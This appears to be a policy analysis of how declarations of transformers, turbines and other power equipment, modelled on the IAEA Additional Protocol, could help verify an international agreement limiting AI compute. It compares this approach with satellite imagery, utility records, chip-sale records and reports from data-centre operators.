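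Under Article 2.a.(ix) of the template, a state that exports equipment listed in Annex II, such as reactor vessels and centrifuge parts, tells the IAEA what each item is, how many it is sending, where the receiving state will use them and when they leave. It reports within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so the agency might not hear of a shipment on 1 January until 30 May. If the IAEA asks, the importing state has 60 days to confirm the details. The corrected version of the template, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1998), makes clear that the importer is confirming what another state reported.

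Suppose Japan reports exporting eight reactor coolant pumps to a country whose only declared reactor uses four. The country would have to either explain the other four pumps or deny a delivery that appears in Japan's shipping records. To hide the purchase completely, it would need help from the Japanese government or from an exporter willing to deceive that government.

The IAEA normally has to let a state explain a discrepancy before asking to visit, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It can then go to the confirmed location at 24 hours' notice, where inspectors may look around, take environmental samples and examine production and shipping records. The state can request "managed access", which limits the inspection to protect trade secrets but still lets inspectors settle the question. If the state cannot provide any access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy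 the agency in other ways. Under the protocol, the IAEA must not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors have to choose which ones to pursue.

Export declarations cover only sales that go ahead, so the IAEA also runs a voluntary outreach programme in which companies report suspicious enquiries, for example from a trading firm that wants specialised vacuum pumps but will not name the user. The programme grew out of the agency's investigation of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Reports from several companies of enquiries they refused may together show what a buyer is trying to build. Turbine makers could report enquiries in the same way, but they would need guidance on what to look for, because developers often have ordinary reasons to approach several makers and keep the site secret.

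### An AI counterpart

An agreement on AI could adapt the nuclear procedure in six steps:

1. **Equipment list.** The parties agree which equipment to declare, for example transformers of 50 MVA or more and generating units of 50 MW or more. They also need a rule for split orders. The nuclear protocol has one for uranium sold for non-nuclear uses: a state must report shipments of less than ten tonnes if they add up to more than ten tonnes to the same country in a year. The IAEA's board can amend the equipment list on expert advice, and changes take effect after four months. AI thresholds would need revising at least as quickly.
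2. **National collection.** Companies report to their own government, which prepares the national declaration. American companies already do this for nuclear exports, and there is a separate form for confirming imports.
3. **Declarations by both sides.** The exporting state gives each unit's serial number, rating, buyer, destination and shipment date. The importing state declares what arrived, and separately lists its AI sites with their expected load and backup capacity.
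4. **Matching.** A computer pairs the records by serial number and adds up the capacity delivered to each site. It flags exports that nobody declared as imports, imports that nobody declared as exports, and sites with far more capacity than their declared load requires.
5. **Questions.** The parties ask the government of the country where the site is located. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. That is enough time to look up a serial number but perhaps not to trace a turbine through three resales.
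6. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit the site, read the nameplates and compare the wiring with the declaration. With the draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year for each party, governments would have to settle most discrepancies by answering questions.

The third step is stricter than the nuclear version, in which the importing state confirms its purchases only when the IAEA asks and may learn from the request what the exporter reported. A government that has to declare its imports before seeing the exporter's list cannot tailor its declaration to match. The AI declaration should also name the buyer, which the nuclear protocol does not require, because an unexplained transformer may well belong to a utility, while an unexplained centrifuge is alarming whoever bought it.

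### A 300 MW site with equipment for 600 MW

Suppose Brazil declares an AI site that will draw 300 MW, including cooling, and South Korea declares the export of eight 80 MVA transformers to the same address. At a power factor of 0.95, they can supply:

8 × 80 × 0.95 = 608 MW

Four of them would be enough for the declared load. Another 300 MW could run and cool about 185,000 H100s. But there are several innocent explanations for the extra capacity, and Brazil could support most of them with documents.

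| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The owner installed full backup | Wiring diagrams showing two sets of four, each able to carry the whole load |
| The site will expand | A permit and grid application for a second phase, with four transformers still unconnected |
| The owner resold or moved four units | A resale notice, and the same serial numbers at another address |
| The site lowers the voltage in two stages | Wiring diagrams showing that four transformers feed the other four, so the same power passes through both sets |
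| The substation also serves other customers | Supply contracts with a town or factory |

The backup explanation is the hardest to check. An honest operator with a fully duplicated (2N) power system would have eight transformers, but the same eight could deliver 600 MW if the operator stopped keeping half in reserve. Inspectors could confirm during a visit that the wiring suits a backup system, but they would not know how the operator used the transformers the following month.

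A sealed meter on each transformer would record that. Inspectors already use such devices on a large scale. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. To limit the number of meters, the agreement could require them only at sites that declare full backup. A site that had declared no backup but received twice the necessary capacity would have to explain the surplus. If Brazil could not explain it credibly, South Korea or another party would have good grounds to request an inspection.

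In the example, Brazil had declared the site. Baker and colleagues distinguish between accounting for all the computing at known data centres and showing that nobody has a hidden one. Matching is better suited to known data centres, because they have a declared load to compare with the deliveries. If the second set of transformers had gone to an undeclared address, the computer would have found a delivery to a place with no declared AI site, as it would for nearly every transformer that a utility buys.

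### How far the analogy holds

Most of the equipment in Annex II is "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. A machine for chopping up spent reactor fuel has no other purpose, so its delivery to an unknown address needs an explanation. An agreement on AI would instead have to cover equipment that mostly goes to power grids and factories.

Nuclear-grade graphite is a closer comparison, because it has uses outside reactors. The protocol sets a minimum purity and density for the graphite, and exporters report it only when shipments to one country exceed 30 tonnes in any 12 months. The exporting government also decides whether the graphite is for reactor use. An AI agreement could similarly let the exporting government leave out transformers it had established were for ordinary substations. That would greatly shorten the list, but its accuracy would depend on how carefully each government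 checked its exporters' customers. A government that wanted to help a customer hide a site could claim the transformers were for the grid.

Equipment made and used in the same country is a more serious problem. When a Chinese factory sells a transformer to a Chinese data centre, no other country has a record of the sale. Export declarations could therefore miss most of the equipment at China's AI sites. They would still cover Chinese equipment sold to the Gulf or South-East Asia, if China and the buyers' governments both took part.

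They would also be lopsided, because the United States imports most of its large transformers. An agreement limited to exports could give China detailed information about American construction while giving the United States little about construction in China. American negotiators would have good reason to reject it.

A separate provision of the nuclear protocol, Article 2.a.(iv), covers domestic manufacturing. States must describe the scale of operations at every location engaged in any of 15 activities, such as assembling centrifuges or making zirconium tubes, and update the descriptions every year. An AI agreement could require the same for transformer and turbine factories. Suppose China declared that its factories had made 1,000 large transformers, exported 200 and delivered 800 to named domestic sites. Importing countries could confirm the exports, but inspectors would need to visit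 the factories and a sample of the domestic sites to check the other two figures.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for close factory monitoring. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor designated factories for 13 years, and to weigh or sometimes x-ray departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A 200-tonne transformer would be hard to sneak past a guarded gate. But the treaty covered a handful of sites, while transformer factories are numerous and mostly serve the public grid. Monitoring only the factories that make the largest units would cost less, but a builder could respond by ordering smaller ones.

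The nuclear system is also least demanding for the kind of country that matters most to an AI agreement. Under the template, recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, choose which measures to accept. The British protocol (UK government, 2024) requires a description of sensitive manufacturing only if it is linked to nuclear fuel operations in a state without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement with a similar exception for the leading AI powers would defeat its own purpose.

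Trade within a region could also go unreported. The European version, *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other states, requires declarations of exports "out of the Community". If an AI agreement copied those words, a German turbine sold to a data centre in Ireland would not have to be declared as an export. The European Union would need to declare deliveries between its members as well.

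### What published designs provide

No published design appears to give declarations of transformers, turbines or cooling plant a central role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes "power supplies, and cooling equipment" in its definition of AI hardware, but the registers it would require every 90 days cover chips and the connections between them, and its production monitoring also concentrates on chips. Negotiators could add large transformers to an annex, still to be written, that would define other "relevant hardware".

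That draft does propose monitoring electricity consumption. It rates this as very useful for international verification of clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but gives it no rating for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. Chip supply-chain tracking gets the top rating all the way down to 16 H100-equivalents. The draft would prohibit unmonitored clusters above that threshold, and a cluster of that size needs less power than many ordinary shops. Equipment declarations would also work poorly for such small clusters, so the draft's focus on chips is understandable.

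*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes registering the supplies and machines used to make advanced chips, from lithography systems to specialised gases, and tracking finished chips from owner to owner. The paper lists no power or cooling equipment among the components, but describes the list as open to additions. Much as in equipment matching, inspectors would compare the registry with factory logs, customs and shipping documents, and data from large computing users. The paper also suggests cutting off electricity to operators who break the rules, which would be easier with a record of who supplied the site's power equipment.

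*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists investment in power infrastructure among the things one state can observe without another's cooperation. Its cooperative checks focus on computing hardware. The main scheme would put special verification devices in data centres and use a jointly verified data centre to run confidential checks. The paper also assumes, pessimistically, that developers will be able to split training efficiently among many small data centres, and a list of large transformers would miss these sites.

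Equipment declarations have a practical advantage over these designs because they need only forms, serial numbers and people to check them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Governments could start with a voluntary exchange, as they did with nuclear exports. In 1993, four years before it approved the protocol, the IAEA's board approved the list that became Annex II for use in a voluntary reporting scheme.

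### Who would hold the data

Wasil and colleagues note that international institutions often verify compliance with agreements, but leave the design of such institutions for AI to future research. The main options for sharing equipment data are direct exchange between two governments, an international agency, and a neutral body that only matches records. In each case, national confidentiality laws would have to allow the transfer.

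Two governments could exchange their lists directly. This would be the quickest arrangement to set up. In a similar arrangement in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared strategic weapons. But each side would receive a map of the transformers that supply the other's largest computing sites, which would be valuable in a war. A two-country exchange would also leave out South Korea, Germany and Japan, which export much of the equipment.

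An international agency could collect data from all of these countries and ask questions in its own name, so that a query about a site in Brazil would not look like an accusation by South Korea. The nuclear protocol requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets through rules on handling information, staff contracts and responses to leaks. But an agency like this takes years to build, and its confidentiality depends on what its most powerful members are entitled to see. The 2025 draft treaty would require the central technical body to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If Japan and Germany declared turbine orders to that body, the US and Chinese governments would receive the order details of Mitsubishi and Siemens Energy, which compete with American and Chinese companies.

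**A neutral matching body** would disclose much less, because it would compare the declarations on a computer that all parties had inspected and report only the discrepancies. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" when it has to repeat parts of AI workloads. An ordinary computer could compare a few thousand equipment records, so the parties would have less hardware to inspect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues more generally that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

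Cryptographic commitments, which Harack and colleagues describe, would stop a government from changing its declaration after seeing the results. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Each government would hand over its string before matching began. If it later had to reveal the file, the others could repeat the calculation to check whether anyone had altered it. Ratings and addresses are easy to guess, so each record would need a long random number added to it. Otherwise, an outsider could try likely entries until one produced the right string. Matching would also require a common format, so that one country did not write "80 MVA" and another "80,000 kVA". The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) sets a common format for nuclear declarations.

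Commitments can also support spot checks on equipment made at home. Suppose China committed to records of 1,000 domestic deliveries, 20 of which gave a false destination, and inspectors chose 100 at random to see in full and check on site. The chance of picking at least one false record would be:

1 − (900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 881/981) ≈ 0.88

If only one record were false, spot checks would have a 10 percent chance of finding it. They also cannot reveal a delivery that China left off the list. The exporter's declaration would reveal the omission if the equipment was imported, but inspectors would need factory records or an informant if it was made in China.

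A matching body could not ask Brazil about its eight transformers or judge whether a wiring diagram was genuine. It would probably be best for that body to run the matches and for a small inspection agency to receive the records for flagged sites only. The exporting countries should have seats on the agency's board, because they would supply much of the data and their companies would suffer most from a leak.

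## What supplier reports add to utility records and satellite images

Governments can already search satellite images for large computing sites, and many could ask electricity companies which customers draw the most power. Supplier reports are worth collecting only if they reveal sites that those two sources would miss or reveal later. Baker and colleagues rank supplier information low, but that doesn't settle whether it meets this condition, because they put satellite images on the same list of supplementary mechanisms.

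| Question | Satellite images | Utility records | Supplier reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest warning | Land clearing, roughly one to four years before operation | Application for a grid connection | Order or slot reservation, up to five years before delivery |
| Smallest site found | About 10 MW | Any metered load, but small ones look ordinary | About 5,000 H100s with a 10 MVA threshold |
| Identity of the user | No | The customer on the contract, who may be a landlord | The buyer, who is often not the user |
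| Off-grid sites | Yes | No | Yes, if the law covers the generating equipment |
| Cooperation needed | None | The utility and its government | The seller's or importer's government |
| Cost | Moderate for known sites, unclear for a worldwide search | Low, because utilities already keep the records | About $5 million to $16 million a year in the earlier US estimate |

### How small a site satellites can find

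According to Koopmanschap and Barten, most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 MW and can be recognised by its cooling equipment. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with a tenth of that computing power can use the same air-cooled chillers as a supermarket, so its cooling equipment no longer distinguishes it.

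The 10 MW figure comes from one piece of open research, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The true limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, because the sample had no sites in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many larger sites the classifier found. A perfect score on 20 sites would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 14 percent, and on 100 sites with up to 3 percent. They acknowledge that the figure rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

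Concealment makes the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI, and may not distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Infrared images could help identify data centres, because a building full of constantly running chips may stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

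### What a public catalogue has found

Epoch AI has the best public record of what investigators can find without special powers. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described a first catalogue of 13 large American sites. They held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15 percent of those delivered worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten apply this 15 percent to a later world total of 20.2 million, but 2.5 million is only about 12 percent of that total.

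Coverage has since grown quickly. It reached 44 percent across 86 sites in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The catalogue now lists 99 sites, which Epoch AI estimates can together draw 20.4 GW.

These percentages are not detection rates. Epoch prioritizes sites with the most computing capacity, with a lower threshold outside the United States to balance its coverage, and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Most sites in the catalogue are still American, so much of the remaining 54 percent may be in places Epoch has not yet tried to document. Epoch also warns that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

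Epoch usually starts with a news report, a company announcement or a database entry, and then uses satellite images to find the exact location and measure the site. For example, after reading in the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Nobody would announce a secret site, so investigators would lack that first lead. A delivery address reported by a transformer maker could provide it.

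Images could also make supplier reports easier to use. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 1,008 of 10,000 orders, nearly all of them wrongly. An analyst who spent 15 minutes looking at an image of each address would need about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. The analyst could then dismiss the housing developments and ordinary grid substations, but couldn't distinguish a factory from a computing cluster inside a factory building.

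Satellite images need not cost much. Epoch uses free, low-resolution images from a European satellite to see when builders clear land and put on roofs, and buys sharper ones to count cooling fans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is a similar non-profit effort. Searching the world for unknown sites would be a far bigger job than following known ones, and neither group's work shows what it would cost.

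### How early each source gives warning

Satellite images cannot show a site before work on it begins. The sites Epoch tracks have taken between just over a year and about 3.6 years from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), and the largest now take less than two years.

Manufacturers usually learn of a project before satellite images can show it. Suppose a site takes 18 months to build and its transformers arrive three months before it opens. At the average wait of 128 weeks, the developer would have ordered them about 32 months before the opening. An authority that received order reports would learn of the project about 14 months before satellites could show cleared land.

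This lead is valuable only if the report names a site. Crusoe ordered turbines for a whole portfolio of data centres, and Entergy accepted a bid for two turbines before Meta approached it. An authority would have learned from a report of either order how much capacity was coming, but not which site to watch by satellite. The lead is also shorter if the developer buys used transformers that can arrive within weeks.

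Utilities may learn of a project even earlier, since a 100 MW grid connection in Northern Virginia takes about seven years. But developers often apply for connections they never use, so early applications are unreliable, like turbine reservations. Supplier reports therefore improve on utility records mainly for developers who do not wait for a grid connection.

### Sites that make their own power

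A utility's records show a large, steady load but not its purpose. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) suggests, based on simulated data, that inspectors may be able to tell whether a known data centre is training a model if they can attach a meter to it. Neither method works if the site has no grid connection and the authority does not know about it.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider generating power off-grid an easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, and one that may attract less notice as ordinary developers build their own power plants. But a builder who avoids the utility still has to get generating equipment. An off-grid site with 100,000 H100s would need about four 50 MW turbines, and only a few companies make, convert or rent out machines of that size. The strongest reason to add supplier reports to utility records is that a builder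 who evades one source is more likely to appear in the other.

Supplier reports would add less to satellite images than to utility records. Turbines usually stand outdoors, and Epoch's image of the Stargate campus in Abilene clearly shows them. The reports would still cover the months before delivery and machines installed indoors. They would miss an off-grid site that ran on many small engines below the reporting threshold.

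### Buildings that look ordinary

Epoch recognises AI data centres by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and substation. Some large sites lack visible cooling equipment. The standard Amazon data centre, for example, has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. Epoch expects such buildings to become rarer as each rack of chips gives off more heat. In China and some other countries, the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building.

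The factory that made the transformers in that building still recorded their ratings. Those records could help an authority estimate a site's power as well as find the site. Epoch estimates power from the number and size of a site's cooling units, which can lead to large errors. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The total rating of the transformers would have revealed the mistake.

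Supplier reports would only slightly improve estimates for a well-documented site. Epoch has six sources for the power capacity of each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene. Their figures range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Transformer ratings alone would give a wider range, because a site with full backup installs twice the capacity it uses.

### How much a second source adds

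The value of supplier reports depends on which sites they find, not only on how many. Suppose, for illustration, that satellite images miss 30 percent of undeclared sites, and that supplier reports catch half of those. The share that both sources miss is:

*m* × (1 − *c*) = 0.30 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.15

Here *m* is the share of undeclared sites that images miss, and *c* is the share of those sites that supplier reports catch. Out of 100 undeclared sites, images would reveal 70 and supplier reports another 15. If there were only one undeclared site, the chance of finding it would rise from 70 to 85 percent.

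The calculation assumes that whatever hides a site from satellites does not also hide it from suppliers, but a builder can often hide it from both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* raises the possibility of sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre. A smelter already has an industrial building, a large electrical load and the transformers to supply it. Satellite images would show nothing unusual, the utility would expect the load, and the builder would not need to order transformers. The only new purchase might be cooling equipment. If all the sites that satellite images missed were of this kind, supplier reports might catch 5 percent of them, and 28 or 29 of the 100 sites would remain hidden.

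Anyone testing a register of supplier reports should check it against sites that are hard to see, such as data centres without visible cooling, and count how many it finds. The share of all sites it covers is the wrong measure, because a register could contain the equipment of 50 out of 100 sites and still add nothing if all 50 were among the 70 that images had already revealed.

The gain also depends on what else the authority has. If utility records already catch half of the 30 sites that images miss, supplier reports that catch half of the rest would add seven or eight sites instead of 15. Koopmanschap and Barten describe images and power records as independent, since a building that looks normal may still draw an abnormal amount of electricity. That holds for honest sites, but a builder who knows about both methods can choose a place where neither would reveal the site.

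### Where supplier reports would add little

Authorities do not need supplier reports to detect campuses that are already publicly known. Meta announced Hyperion, for example, and reporters, regulators and satellites have tracked it since. A supplier report could help establish its capacity or record an expansion, but an authority could get better information by asking Meta or Entergy.

Supplier reports would also add little in a country that buys its equipment from domestic suppliers and does not share its records. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia using satellite images and public sources, without needing help from Huawei or the Chinese government. They estimated that the campus's AI computing equipment could draw up to 286 MW, and that it had about 7 percent of the computing capacity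 of Colossus 2. If Chinese factories supplied the campus's transformers, a foreign authority would get no supplier reports about the campus unless China agreed to provide them.

None of the three sources can reliably reveal small sites. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kW, as much as many ordinary American businesses with refrigeration or equipment that runs all night. Research can need even less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers used less computing capacity than eight H100s provide to work out about half of the new methods in two leading models. Scher knows of no mechanism that could reliably find every cluster of that size. One server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW, so its owner would not need to buy a transformer.

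### Reports from chip sellers

An authority could instead ask the companies that sell AI chips, since the chips have few other uses. Most of their sales go to a small group of buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. A law would need to cover more than sales, because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres and may never sell them.

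The draft agreement shows how such reports could work. Owners of clusters above its threshold would declare them, and national authorities would compare the declarations with complete records of where chips had gone. International inspectors would check samples of the sales data. If a company had bought 20,000 chips and declared 12,000, the authority could ask where the other 8,000 were. It would have a much vaguer question to ask about a surplus transformer. Chip records would also work for clusters far too small to need heavy electrical equipment.

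Chip sales records identify only the first buyer, and chips are easy to move. The records also cannot fully account for chips that companies sold before the law, that smugglers diverted, or that a country made for itself. By Koopmanschap and Barten's rough estimate, about a million chips have no known owner. If each were equal to an H100, running and cooling them all would take about 1.6 GW. A single site of that size would need at least 29 transformers of 60 MVA, and both satellite images and supplier reports would have a good chance of revealing it. But the owner could spread the chips over 200 sites of 5,000 each. Satellites might miss these smaller sites, and each would need only one 10 MVA transformer.

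Supplier reports would therefore be most useful as a check on chip records, for cases where someone had gathered many untraced chips in one place. They would be a poor replacement for those records.

### Reports from data centre operators

The companies that run data centres know each site's address, its power supply and usually its customers. A government can make demands of its own companies even when they operate abroad, so it matters where the operators are based.

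*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, in 123 countries and worth about $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, or 48 percent by investment value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, they operated 27 percent, or 56 percent by value. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of all projects by value, which is probably an underestimate because data on China are scarce.

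Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an industry estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If investment value is a fair guide to capacity outside the country, the US government could have a legal claim over:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

or about 76 percent of world capacity. This is a rough upper range for what it could actually oversee. Host countries might object, and Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with them. They also could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment value. Many of those projects were still at the planning stage, and some may since have chosen American operators.

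The study's data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom. It also covers only publicly known projects, because the researchers searched country by country for "sovereign compute projects" and then checked news articles, government announcements and industry reports. They could not have found a secret cluster this way, and its owner would probably run it without an outside operator.

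For ordinary sites, operator reports would give an authority better information than supplier reports on almost every question, including who uses the computers, which is the question suppliers answer worst. Supplier reports would mainly help the authority notice operators that failed to report.

Supplier reports could also cover some sites where the US government has no operator to ask. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects without an identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. If an Indian company built an off-grid site with turbines from GE Vernova, the US government could require GE Vernova to report the export, even though the government had no direct authority over the Indian company.
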